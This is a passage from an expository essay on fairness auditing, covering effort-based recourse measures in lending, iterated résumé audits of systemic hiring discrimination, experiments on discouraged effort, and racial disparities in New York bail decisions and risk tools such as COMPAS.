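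### A price that is the same for everyone

Even a reliable gap would show only that rejected women would have to change more than rejected men. It wouldn't show that each change was harder for them, because Fang and colleagues assigned the same effort to a given change for women and men. In their audit, earning an extra $10,000 counts as the same effort for a nurse earning $40,000, a lawyer earning $200,000, and someone whose employer keeps passing her over for promotion. A barrier that makes improvement harder therefore has no effect on measured effort.

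The researchers' example of an individual applicant has the same problem. This person earns $92,000, has a credit score of 662 and is applying alone. The researchers offer five plans for getting approved, all of which require a co-borrower and a raise of between $7,000 and $99,000. An applicant with a working spouse could ask their spouse to co-borrow, but a single parent might have nobody to ask.

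The formula can represent such barriers if *W* varies between people. If a raise is twice as hard for one applicant to get, her weight on income should be 4, because the formula takes a square root. In the two-feature example without knock-on effects, her effort rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and her easiest route changes from 20 points and $15,000 to 27 points and $5,000. If every change is twice as hard for her, her effort doubles to 1.

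Fang and colleagues say a lender could set the weights using its own expertise, estimate them from how past applicants' files changed, or let applicants describe their own circumstances. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) also includes the relative effort of different changes in its measure.

None of these sources is reliable enough to establish how strongly a barrier holds someone back. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate. Past files show how quickly a group's incomes rose, but not whether a slow rise was due to barriers or to less effort. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi assume that differences between groups in a feature most likely come from circumstances. This lets them estimate from the data how much effort a change takes, but the estimates depend mostly on that assumption.

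Subsidizing changes for a disadvantaged group can also backfire. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that when a decision-maker subsidizes changes for the group that finds them harder to make, both groups can end up worse off on average, because the decision-maker may respond by setting a stricter standard. Their model concerns people who change their features to look better qualified, so the result applies less clearly to applicants who actually become safer borrowers.

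### When the same attempt is less likely to succeed

A barrier can also lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Someone who gets one job offer for every ten applications has to apply twice as often, on average, as someone who gets one for every five. A formula that counts only the resulting raise would treat them alike. In *How Much Effort Is Enough?* (2025), the published version of their paper, Bell and colleagues argue that members of different groups may not be equally able to act on the same advice, and so may have different chances of reversing a rejection.

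Their 2024 simulation started with 1,000 applicants competing for 100 places per round. Successful applicants left, rejected ones could improve their scores and reapply, and 100 new people joined each round. Selection was close to demographic parity throughout, but the weaker members of the disadvantaged group began with lower scores than their counterparts in the advantaged group. The table compares the disadvantaged group with the advantaged one after 20 rounds, for a starting difference of three standard deviations. It includes only people who succeeded after at least one rejection.

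| Expected improvement in disadvantaged group | Effort per success | Rounds to success |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of the advantaged group | 1.43 times | 2.5 more |
| The same | 1.64 times | 1.6 more |
| Twice that of the advantaged group | 1.61 times | 0.2 fewer |

The disadvantaged group had to improve about twice as fast just to succeed as soon as the other group.

Bell and colleagues' remedy is to fill places from each group separately, in proportion to the group's size, which resembles Roemer's comparison within types. When the groups improved at the same rate, this reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and almost eliminated the delay. But when the disadvantaged group improved twice as fast, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.67, probably because its members now had to compete with each other, and so against people who were improving faster. Separate selection also sometimes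 passes over people with higher scores, a problem the researchers left for later work.

The simulation can't separate effort from circumstance, because it defines effort as the improvement in a person's score. A group that improves half as fast might be trying half as hard, or trying just as hard against a stronger barrier.

Real data might help, but Bell and colleagues know of no public data set that follows people as they act on recourse advice. US lenders do give rejected applicants reasons, such as having too many cards with high balances, but don't specify how many cards would be acceptable.

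### When the gap reflects risk

A group's rejected members may have to change more to be approved because they are more likely to default. Fang and colleagues accept this and say that an effort gap "is not by itself evidence of unfair treatment". They treat the gap as a reason to look for a model that predicts about as well and imposes a more equal burden. In their data, women and men default at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether risk explains the gap, because those rates cover all borrowers and the gap concerns only the rejected ones.

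Lenders had granted all these loans, so the data include whether the "rejected" borrowers repaid. An auditor could compare repayment by women and men at the same distance from approval. If the women repaid more often, the model overestimates their risk, and moving them closer to approval would correct that error. If both repaid equally often, the gap reflects a difference in risk, at least as far as one can tell from the payment records.

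Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equalizing recourse "lowers the bar" for disadvantaged groups, because people who make it assume the original standard was right. They are right that this assumption needs checking, but a lender shouldn't assume the opposite either.

Even an accurate prediction may reflect earlier disadvantage. Bynum and colleagues suggest asking whether a qualification measures only what is morally relevant or also people's access to resources. Income reflects both. When the difference in risk is real, as when people's hometowns have shaped their credit records, the remedy is a structural intervention such as help with the down payment, rather than a different weight in an effort formula.

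### Effort already made and effort still needed

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling recourse, the distance to approval, "effort". They argue that a person's effort should depend only on their own history, whereas recourse changes whenever the lender changes its model. Someone who has worked two jobs for years has made the same effort whichever bank they apply to, but one bank might reject them by a wide margin and another might approve them.

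This is a good reason not to use recourse to measure what someone deserves. For auditing a lender, though, it is useful that recourse depends on the model, because the lender can change how much its model requires of applicants next, even though it can't change what they did in the past.

Their other objection is that recourse is undefined for people already approved, so it can't be part of a distance defined for every pair of applicants, which Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness requires. Fang and colleagues' formula for logistic regression avoids this problem by giving approved applicants an effort of zero. But someone who barely qualified and someone who qualified easily then both get zero, which makes the formula a poor measure of similarity.

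Past and remaining effort can also rank applicants in opposite orders. A woman who has raised her income from $20,000 to $45,000 may be close to qualifying, while a man whose income has fallen from $90,000 to $30,000 may be far from it. If their inertias were equal, she would score higher on the force formula, but he would have the greater burden on the forward measure.

If the lender rejects the two women with identical loan applications, the forward measure gives both the same remaining effort, whatever each did to get this far, unless someone weights the changes differently for each woman. Doubling the weight of every change for the woman who grew up poor would double her remaining effort, just as doubling her inertia would double her past effort in the force formula.

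## Hiring experiments on inherited discrimination and discouraged effort

How much extra credit someone deserves for overcoming a barrier depends on how the barrier affected their record and behavior. Credit and court files rarely show this, but experiments can, because the researchers create the barrier and know who faced it. Many of the useful experiments study hiring and build on the résumé audit, which tests for direct discrimination by varying only the applicant's name.

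In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications for graduate jobs to test a model in which employers discriminate more when hiring depends on subjective judgment.

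These audits miss any discrimination that happened before the application. If employers kept real Black applicants from getting a first job, an audit can't detect it, because the researchers list that job on every résumé. Lending studies that control for credit scores likewise miss earlier discrimination that affected those scores. A Chicago Booth article recounts how the journalist Michael Hobbes ridiculed these studies for removing the influence of every other racist system before looking for racism.

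### Griggs and the choice of reference qualification

Bohren and colleagues therefore measure two more quantities. Total discrimination is the gap in treatment between groups among people with the same reference qualification. Systemic discrimination is what remains of that gap after subtracting direct discrimination. Both measures depend on the reference qualification, so choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion.

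According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the company required a diploma and used intelligence tests, but intended neither to measure whether someone could learn a particular job. Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* describes the unanimous ruling as an early version of "disparate impact", the legal doctrine that a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if it applies to everyone.

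In an invented example, 100 white and 100 Black employees want to transfer. All were equally able when they started school, but 60 of the white employees and 30 of the Black employees finished high school. The company transfers everyone with a diploma and nobody else. The table shows the gap in transfer rates among people who count as equally qualified.

| Reference qualification | If everyone can do the job | If only those with diplomas can do the job |
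|---|---|---|
| Having a diploma | 0 points | 0 points |
| Ability to do the job | 30 points | 0 points |
| Ability on starting school | 30 points | 30 points |

The table contains no direct discrimination, so every gap is systemic. An auditor who compares people with the same diploma status will always clear the company, while one who compares people with the same ability to do the job will clear it only if the diploma matters for the work. Bohren and colleagues point out that comparing people by ability matches disparate impact law, which lets employers keep requirements that the business needs. An auditor who starts the comparison at the beginning of school will find a gap whether or not the diploma matters. If it does matter, the company can't close that gap by dropping the requirement, because it would only be transferring people who can't do the work.

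The auditor also has to decide which causes to include. In an October 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues describe a person's career as a series of linked decisions by teachers, employers, lenders and others. They count a gap as systemic only if it began with direct discrimination in one of the decisions under study. They call it an open debate whether to include differences in preferences as a cause, as when a woman picks a job with flexible hours because of her upbringing.

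All of these quantities are group averages. An audit by race or sex would find no discrimination between the two women with identical loan applications, since both are white. An auditor could instead compare people who grew up poor with people who did not, but the result would still be an average and would not show how much poverty held back a particular applicant.

### Distorted records and missing skills

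In the table's left column, discrimination in schooling affected who has a diploma but not who can do the job, so the diploma is a misleading signal. Bohren and colleagues call this informational systemic discrimination. In the right column, discrimination in schooling left some people without skills they need, which they call technological systemic discrimination.

Correcting a misleading signal can itself count as direct discrimination. A judge who gives less weight to a Black defendant's prior charges, because police are quicker to charge Black people, treats the same record differently by race, but this offsets the systemic kind. (Whether the law allows it is another matter.)

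Such a correction can't supply a missing skill, but it may help give people a reason to develop one. Bohren and colleagues cite a study of French chess by De Sousa and Niederle. When teams had to include a minimum number of women, female players improved across France but not in other countries, presumably because it had become worthwhile to invest in them.

### Three sets of résumés

To measure systemic discrimination directly, Bohren and colleagues designed what they call an iterated audit. It adds a third set of résumés to the usual two. In their 2023 working paper, the sets were:

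| Set | Names | Work history | Résumés with an entry-level job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | What white applicants obtain | 2 of 6 |
| B | Black | What white applicants obtain | 2 of 6 |
| C | Black | What Black applicants obtain | 1 of 6 |

The work histories came from a 2003 audit by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which 34% of white applicants for entry-level jobs got further in the application process, against 14% of Black applicants with the same qualifications. Sets A and B differ only in the names, so the gap between them is direct discrimination. Sets B and C differ only in work history, so the gap between them is systemic. The gap between A and C is the total:

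*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*).

The researchers recruited 208 hiring managers who were looking for staff. Each manager rated four résumés from 1 to 10 for how likely they would be to hire the applicant. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to suggest real applicants to them. The researchers also told the managers about Pager's findings, so they knew why Black applicants might have less experience.

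| Quantity | Gap in rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Direct | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Systemic | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The total gap is 19% of a standard deviation, and more than four fifths of it is systemic. A conventional audit would have compared only sets A and B and found almost no gap.

The total gap is more certain than its split into direct and systemic discrimination. With a standard error of 0.21, direct discrimination could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5, a range that includes the size of the total gap. The systemic part narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It also seems large, because Sets B and C differ by one job in every six résumés. A gap of 0.39 therefore implies that a single entry-level job raised a rating by about 2.3 points, nearly a standard deviation. Imas (2023), in *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*,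 registered the experiment nine months after it ended, so the registration isn't evidence that the team planned these comparisons in advance.

The design also can't show whether the managers thought an earlier job had taught people something or only proved they were employable, and the best remedy depends on which it was.

### Why knowing about the bias did not remove it

Another experiment in the working paper tested whether people correct for a bias when they know exactly how large it is. The researchers randomly assigned 100 workers, who solved simple counting tables, to two groups. They gave each worker a noisy score that was, on average, one point too high in one group and one point too low in the other. Another 300 participants saw these scores and earned a bonus for guessing how many tables a worker had solved. All of them knew about the bias, but only some could see which group each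 worker was in.

Participants who could not see a worker's group guessed 0.85 tables lower for workers in the disadvantaged group than for equally productive workers in the other group. Participants who could see the group had all the information they needed to correct this error, but a gap of 0.46 remained. Another 400 participants then saw only the guesses made without knowledge of the group. The gap in their guesses was 0.95 if they could not see the group and 1.04 if they could. Bohren and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, a tendency to credit results to the person and overlook the situation. They suggest that the second set of participants may also have assumed that the first had already made the correction.

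Here too, the result depends on the reference qualification. Among workers with the same noisy score, the first raters who could see workers' group guessed 0.66 tables higher for the disadvantaged group. A conventional audit would therefore report discrimination in that group's favor, even though its members still got lower guesses than equally productive workers in the other group. A lender that adjusted scores for hardship could likewise be accused of favoring disadvantaged applicants, even if its adjustment was too small.

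### How one rejection leads to another

Bohren and colleagues reported a different set of experiments in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. One follows racial discrimination through two rounds of hiring, and the other concerns recommendation letters. The figures below are from the article's October 2024 draft.

For the hiring experiment, the researchers sent about 1,000 fictitious applications to car-industry firms, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gap. These are the shares that led to a callback:

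| | White name | Black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Discrimination was worst against people looking for their first job, and previous work experience helped Black applicants most. The evidence that experience narrows the gap is suggestive, significant only at the 10% level. Black applicants therefore face the most discrimination when they are trying to get the experience that could reduce it later.

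How much this matters depends on how many jobs people can apply for. Hiring managers in the industry estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. Assuming that employers decide independently, the published rates imply these chances of getting a first job:

| Applications | White applicant | Black applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| 5 | 53% | 31% | 22 points |
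| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 18 | 93% | 74% | 19 points |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The difference in work history is greatest when the number of openings is moderate, because hardly anyone gains experience when there are very few and almost everyone does when there are very many. Bohren and colleagues report that in the typical area in the study, which had eight openings, direct discrimination in the second round accounts for only about half of total discrimination.

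That division depends on the order of the calculation. An iterated audit could use a fourth set of résumés, with white names and the work history that Black applicants obtain. The next table continues the rough calculation, assuming eight applications in each round and using the managers' estimate that 71% of callbacks to experienced applicants lead to an offer.

| Name | Work history | Gets a job in the second round |
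|---|---|---|
| White | White applicants' | 82% |
| Black | White applicants' | 71% |
| Black | Black applicants' | 62% |
| White | Black applicants' | 78% |

Giving Black applicants the white work history would remove 9 points of the 20-point gap, which agrees with the researchers' figure of nearly half. Giving white applicants the Black work history would remove only 4, because employers care less about white applicants' experience. By that measure, only a fifth of the gap is systemic. Both figures are correct but measure slightly different things. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the decomposition can matter and offer an average of the two. The larger figure suits an auditor who wants to know how much better Black applicants would do without the earlier discrimination.

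### Recommendation letters

The second published experiment deals with recommendation letters, a signal too complicated to reduce to a line on a résumé. The researchers gave a large language model identical résumés for science and technology jobs, some with a man's name and some with a woman's, and had it write the letters. In these, one man "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software. Real letters show a similar pattern. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, found that women on the academic job market in economics got fewer letters about their ability and more "grindstone" letters, which praise hard work.

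The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates from three sets: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters, and women with letters written for women. The managers proposed wages 21% higher for the men with men's letters than for the women with women's letters, and also gave the men higher ratings for hiring. The differences between men and women with the same letters were small and not statistically significant, so almost all of the women's disadvantage came from the letters.

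The effect of the letters would be hard to edit out. When the researchers scored the letters for traits such as ability, leadership and independence, the scores explained hardly any of the gap, so deleting a list of suspect words might not fix the problem. The iterated audit can measure the letters' overall effect without identifying which phrases cause it, but it therefore gives an employer little guidance on what to change.

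### Working less for a fair employer

In these experiments, earlier discrimination affected what employers could see about a person, but it can also affect how hard the person works. In a test of this in the 2023 working paper, 100 participants chose how many counting tables to solve, from none to ten. Two imaginary companies then paid them for the same work, each using its own noisy measure of output.

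The unfair company added 30 cents to one group's pay and deducted 30 cents from the other's. The fair company used the same rule for everyone. Each participant chose once as a member of the favored group and once as a member of the disfavored group, so differences in ability could not affect the comparison.

| | Unfair company | Fair company |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay gap | $0.74 | $0.12 |
| Gap due to the unfair rule | $0.60 | $0.00 |
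| Gap due to working less | $0.14 | $0.12 |

People solved fewer tables when they expected unfair treatment, so the fair company paid them about 20% less. At ten cents a table, that is a drop of a little over one table. The fair company's records accurately showed that the disfavored group had produced less, but the group had produced less only because of what another company was doing.

Bohren and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower return people expected from their work, but the payment rule doesn't quite fit that explanation. The penalty was 30 cents however much someone did, so one more table earned people in either group about 20 cents from the two companies combined. Someone who cared only about money had no reason to slow down. Participants may instead have felt discouraged or resentful, or may have misjudged the incentives, although the researchers checked that they understood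 the rules. In the Coate and Loury model, by contrast, the return to training really is lower.

This evidence is modest because the stakes were small (about 20 cents a table), participants could compare their treatment in the two groups, and the published article includes two other experiments but not this one. Still, the experiment shows that a fair employer's accurate record of effort can reflect someone else's discrimination.

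### What people think discouraged workers deserve

Anyone designing a score that credits effort has to treat this lower effort either as the worker's own choice or as part of the barrier. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) tested which view ordinary people take. He hired workers online to find email addresses and used a lottery to set each worker's pay at 50 cents or 10 cents per address. Workers who knew they would get the high rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those who knew they would get the low rate.

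Andre then showed pairs of workers, one paid at each rate, to 653 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. They could divide each pair's earnings however they thought fair, and for some pairs he carried out their decisions. Half of them judged workers who had learned their rates only after finishing, so the rates could not have influenced how many tasks they completed. The other half judged workers who had known their rates from the start. Both halves saw the same numbers of completed tasks.

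| | Share of earnings for the low-rate worker |
|---|---|
| If nobody changed the division | 31.9% |
| Workers learned their rates afterward | 44.1% |
| Workers knew their rates beforehand | 43.6% |

Participants compensated the low-rate worker for the bad luck of being paid less per task. They gave no extra compensation when the low rate had also discouraged that worker from trying. The estimate rules out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points. Andre also combined this experiment with two variations, for a total of 2,409 people, and estimated an effect of zero.

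Participants guessed that workers do 3.46 times as many tasks for the high rate as for the low rate, close to the true figure of 3.33, so ignorance of the effect does not explain this result. Andre also ran a version in which he told participants about the effect just before they decided and showed them comments from workers who said the low rate wasn't worth their time. The low-rate worker still got only 43.5%.

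People knew that the low rate discourages workers on average, but they did not know whether a particular worker would have done more at the high rate. For a further experiment with 945 people, Andre had new workers commit in advance to how many tasks they would do at each rate. Some participants then learned that the low-rate worker would have matched the other worker's effort at the high rate. They gave him 9.7 percentage points more than participants who learned that he would not have worked any harder. Participants who learned neither treated him much as if he would not have worked harder, which Andre calls a "burden of the doubt".

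Even with this information, people disagreed. Andre estimates that 40% of Americans would reward what workers actually did and 28% what they would have done in equal circumstances. Another 16% would leave earnings as they are, and 15% would always split them equally.

The inequality in these experiments came from a lottery, which many people consider fair. Andre finds that such details can affect which principle people apply, but he got similar results with stories about plainly unfair situations. In one, a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion that a racist boss would never give him. Most respondents (81%) considered his circumstances unfair, but 96% considered the unequal outcome fair.

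Nguyen and colleagues' survey left open whether people would give extra credit to someone who had faced greater disadvantage, and these results help answer that question. Andre's participants compensated people for a barrier that reduced the reward for a given effort, but when a barrier reduced the effort itself, they wanted proof of what the person would have done without it.

### Correcting a score for discouragement

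A score can include an average correction. The high rate made workers do about 3.3 times as much work, so an auditor could multiply every low-rate worker's output by 3.3. Inertia plays essentially the same role in the force formula. The right average is known in Andre's experiment because a lottery assigned the rates. Childhood poverty isn't randomly assigned, so a court or lender would have to estimate the multiplier from much weaker evidence.

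Even the right average can be badly wrong for individuals. The table applies that average to three low-rate workers. Andre's participants judged the first two cases, and the third is invented.

| Tasks completed | Tasks at the high rate | Credit after multiplying by 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 50 |

The second worker, whom the low rate discouraged most, gave up completely and gets no credit, because any multiple of zero is zero. The third worker was not discouraged at all and gets more than three times the credit for what he did. Roemer's ranking within types would need no multiplier, but it would also place the second worker at the bottom.

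Many people would object to correcting for discouragement even if the correction were accurate. One participant who knew what the disadvantaged worker would have done without the disadvantage explained, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Andre gives two arguments for this position. The first is that people may behave worse if they aren't held responsible for their choices. The second is that the worker who did more spent time and effort on the work, while the discouraged worker had that time for other things. But he also notes that it seems inconsistent to say circumstances should not affect what people deserve, and then to let them do so by influencing people's choices.

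One could accept part of each view, which would justify a partial correction. The low rate explains why workers did less on average, but workers on the same low rate still made different choices, and it seems reasonable to hold them partly responsible for those. When one worker had done 35 tasks and the other had done 15 but would have done 35 at the high rate, participants gave the second worker 33% of the money on average, between the 30% that matches his actual work and the 50% that matches what he would have done.

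The average is a poor guide to what people believe, though, because hardly anyone chose a compromise. In that case, 87% of the decisions were within five points of 50%, 30% or the 8% he had originally earned. If an auditor set a partial correction at the public's average, few people would consider the result fair, because they disagree about the principle.

*Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy* (Durlauf, 2026) distinguishes merit as a reward for past achievement from merit as the contribution a person can be expected to make. An employer or lender may care more about the second, and in that case discouragement matters only if it will continue. Someone who slowed down because of an unfair employer may work normally after leaving, so their past effort would understate how well they will do. If the next employer is just as unfair, their record may predict their future output quite well,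 and the way to raise that output is to change how the employer treats them.

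## New York City bail: comparing defendants of equal risk

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) asked whether New York City judges released white and Black defendants at the same rate when those defendants would have had the same outcome after release. That outcome is their reference qualification. They relied on the city's almost random assignment of defendants to bail judges, because researchers can't send judges fictitious defendants the way they send employers fictitious résumés.

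A New York bail hearing takes place shortly after an arrest and usually lasts a few minutes. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation from a six-item checklist, and can release the person on a promise to return, set bail, order supervised release or refuse bail. US bail judges are supposed to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means missed court dates and new arrests before the case ends. (New York's law mentions only missed court dates.)

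The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Among defendants who came before the same court in the same period, the gap was 6.8 points.

### Selective outcomes

Some of this gap could reflect a real difference in risk. To find out how much, an auditor needs to know what each defendant would have done if released, but court records show this only for people who were released. Computer scientists call this the "selective labels" problem. Bail makes it worse because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, some people stay in jail because they can't pay. The data therefore also leave out poor defendants whom a judge was willing to release.

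Adjusting for criminal history, charge and other characteristics reduces the gap to 5.2 points, but part of that reduction may only hide the effect of earlier discrimination on defendants' records.

### An imaginary judge who releases everyone

New York's judges rotate through court shifts, so two people arrested at the same time and place may get a strict judge or a lenient one by luck. Each judge therefore sees roughly the same mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be a good estimate of the average risk among all defendants.

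No judge releases every defendant, but some come close. As an invented example, suppose four judges release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their Black defendants, and 28%, 31%, 34% and 37% of those released go on to miss court or get arrested. Each ten-point increase in the release rate raises the misconduct rate by three points, because more lenient judges also release riskier people. Extending the line to a judge who releases 100% gives an average risk of 40% for Black defendants.

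Arnold and colleagues did this separately by race, with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They estimated an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

The averages are enough to work out how often judges released people with the same outcome. Let μ be a group's average risk, *m* the share of the group that was released and then committed misconduct, and *n* the share that was released and did not. Judges released *m*/μ of the people who would have committed misconduct and *n*/(1 − μ) of those who would not.

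Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, reanalyzed the New York data and report the adjusted averages needed for this calculation. For Black defendants, *m* is 22.9% and *n* is 46.8%, so the two release rates are 22.9/43.6 = 53% and 46.8/56.4 = 83%. The same steps for white defendants give:

| If released, the defendant would | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
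|---|---|---|---|
| Miss court or get arrested | 60% | 53% | 7.0 points |
| Do neither | 85% | 83% | 2.5 points |

About 39% of all defendants belong in the first row, so the average gap is 0.39 × 7.0 + 0.61 × 2.5 = 4.3 points. Arnold and colleagues estimate 4.2 points, or 62% of the adjusted gap. The rest of the adjusted gap reflects the difference in average risk.

"Equal risk" is therefore a slightly loose description of the people being compared, who would have had the same outcome but may not have looked equally risky on the day. A judge can't know the outcome in advance, and may treat people differently because one group's average risk is higher. Arnold and colleagues count this as discrimination even if the judge's estimate is accurate. Using a further model of how judges decide, they found evidence both of this and of bias, meaning a stricter standard for Black defendants.

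To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more white defendants. An estimated 87% of judges had a gap in the same direction. Also adjusting for criminal history and charge reduced the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points, which suggests that judges' use of defendants' records accounts for some of the disparity.

### How much depends on the curve

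The weak point is the extension from real judges to the imaginary one. The gap is 4.2 points with the flexible curve but 5.4 with a straight line. Kolesár and colleagues therefore dropped both. In the invented example, the judge who releases 90% of defendants sees misconduct from 37% of them, or 33% of everyone assigned to her. We don't know how many of the other 10% would have committed misconduct, but the average risk must lie between 33%, if none would have, and 43%, if all would have.

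Kolesár and colleagues combine such ranges across judges and put the gap at equal outcomes between 4.0 and 8.2 points, or between 1.0 and 9.6 after allowing for sampling error. This is good evidence that judges treated the groups differently, but it is much less certain that the different treatment explains two thirds of the overall gap.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from Utah to address the missing outcomes differently. It proposes a score based on what would happen under decisions the judge didn't make. The data come from an experiment that randomly provided or withheld the PSA, the pretrial risk tool described earlier. Utah's judges made their first decision from paper files, without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. They can therefore compare released and detained people whose files look alike, with less worry that the judge noticed something the data don't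 record. That would be harder to rule out in New York, where judges see the defendant.

### A model without race as an input

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same method to a model that combined many decision trees. They trained it on data from released defendants, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender, and set the cut-off to recommend release for 73% of people, the same share that judges released.

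Even with race left out, the model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same outcome, the gap was 7.9 points. A simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool had a gap of 9.1 points overall and 6.7 points among defendants with the same outcome.

The published averages again show where the gap comes from:

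| If released, the defendant would | White defendants recommended for release | Black defendants recommended for release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss court or get arrested | 65% | 49% | 16.5 points |
| Do neither | 85% | 83% | 2.5 points |

Most of the disparity is among people who would have committed misconduct, where white defendants get more undeserved leniency. The second row matters more to anyone worried mainly about jailing people who would have caused no trouble, and in that row the model does about as well as the judges. Anyone who thinks the same conduct should bring the same treatment will also object to the disparity in the first row.

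The paper cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, which found that a predictive model could be more accurate than existing judges and also reduce racial disparities. The paper's own results therefore don't show that courts should prefer judges to models. Among people with the same recommendation, Black defendants tended to have higher misconduct rates than white defendants. By that measure, the model was too lenient to Black defendants, so the 7.9-point gap doesn't show that it overstated their risk.

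### When the same conduct leads to different arrest rates

All these comparisons treat misconduct as a fact about the defendant. But one person may miss court because he decided not to go, and another because the bus didn't come, her employer wouldn't let her leave, or the notice went to an apartment she had lost. The audit treats both as having the same outcome, so it can't distinguish effort from circumstance, and the paper doesn't claim that it can. The paper acknowledges that policing, housing and jobs may all affect the risk it measures, and deliberately holds those influences fixed to isolate the effect of the bail decision.

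This can hide a disadvantage completely. Suppose two men each commit three minor drug offenses while awaiting trial. Police make an arrest for one offense in five in the first man's neighborhood, and for one in ten in the second's. If arrests are independent, the first man's chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, and the second's is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

Now take 100 men like each of them, and suppose judges release 60% of those who would get arrested and 85% of those who would not, in both neighborhoods:

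| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses per man | 3 | 3 |
| Would get arrested | 49 | 27 |
| Released | 73 | 78 |
| Gap among men with the same arrest outcome | None | None |

Judges release five fewer men from the heavily policed neighborhood, although all 200 men behaved alike. An audit that compares men with the same arrest outcome attributes the whole difference to risk and finds no discrimination. If the audit compared men by their offenses instead, it would attribute the whole difference to unequal treatment.

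Arnold and colleagues accept this point. They write that their estimate is probably too low if New York police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same new crime. They also repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates as misconduct and found a similar disparity. That makes policing an unlikely explanation for their main result, but it doesn't account for the bus or the employer.

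### What the COMPAS dispute was about

The same example explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. Suppose a tool gives every man in the first neighborhood a score of 49% and every man in the second 27%, and a court treats anything above 40% as high risk. The scores are calibrated, as COMPAS's defenders said its scores were. But the court would treat all 51 men in the first neighborhood who would not get arrested as high risk, and none of the 73 in the second. This is an extreme version of the disparity ProPublica complained about. If the tool predicted offenses instead of arrests, all 200 men would get the same score, and calibration would no longer conflict with equal false positive rates.

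Leaving location out of the model, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend, would give everyone a score of 38%, which is fair to men who behave alike. But an auditor with only arrest data could mistake this improvement for an error. Because 49% of the first group would get arrested, the new score would look too low for them and too high for the others.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the real tool, COMPAS, has this problem. They call it biased "as a measure of reoffense" but not as a measure of rearrest. They cite figures that put Black people at 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. This matters because any new misdemeanor or felony counts as reoffending under the COMPAS developer's guide, so a drug arrest counts as much as a robbery.

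Policing probably explains part of the conflict over COMPAS, but nobody knows how much. Fogliato and colleagues found that police did not arrest Black offenders more often for robbery or assault, which suggests that the amount depends on the offense. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) treats offending as unobserved and represents the bias in arrest data with a number, α. An auditor can then try different values of α and check whether a conclusion about a tool still holds. This is more honest than choosing one value, though it may leave the auditor without an answer.

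### Taking earlier disadvantage out of the inputs

In a follow-up published in 2025, the New York researchers tried to repair the model instead of only auditing it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, the manuscript version, consider scores that add up weighted inputs. If Γ*ₖ* is the racial difference in input *k* among people with the same outcome, and β*ₖ* is the weight on that input, then the racial difference in scores among those people is

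Δ = Σ*ₖ* Γ*ₖ*β*ₖ*.

Suppose that among defendants with the same outcome, 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a felony conviction, and that a conviction adds 10 points to the score. Convictions then make Black defendants' scores 0.10 × 10 = 1 point higher on average than white defendants'. Subtracting 0.10 from this input for every Black defendant removes that difference, so a conviction counts as 0.90 and no conviction as −0.10. Repeating this for every input brings Δ to zero.

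With 12 ordinary inputs, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, the conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same outcome. The adjusted model removed this difference and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from correcting the model for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, which by itself cut the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial difference then made the model slightly less accurate, although the researchers call the combined result a rare "free lunch".

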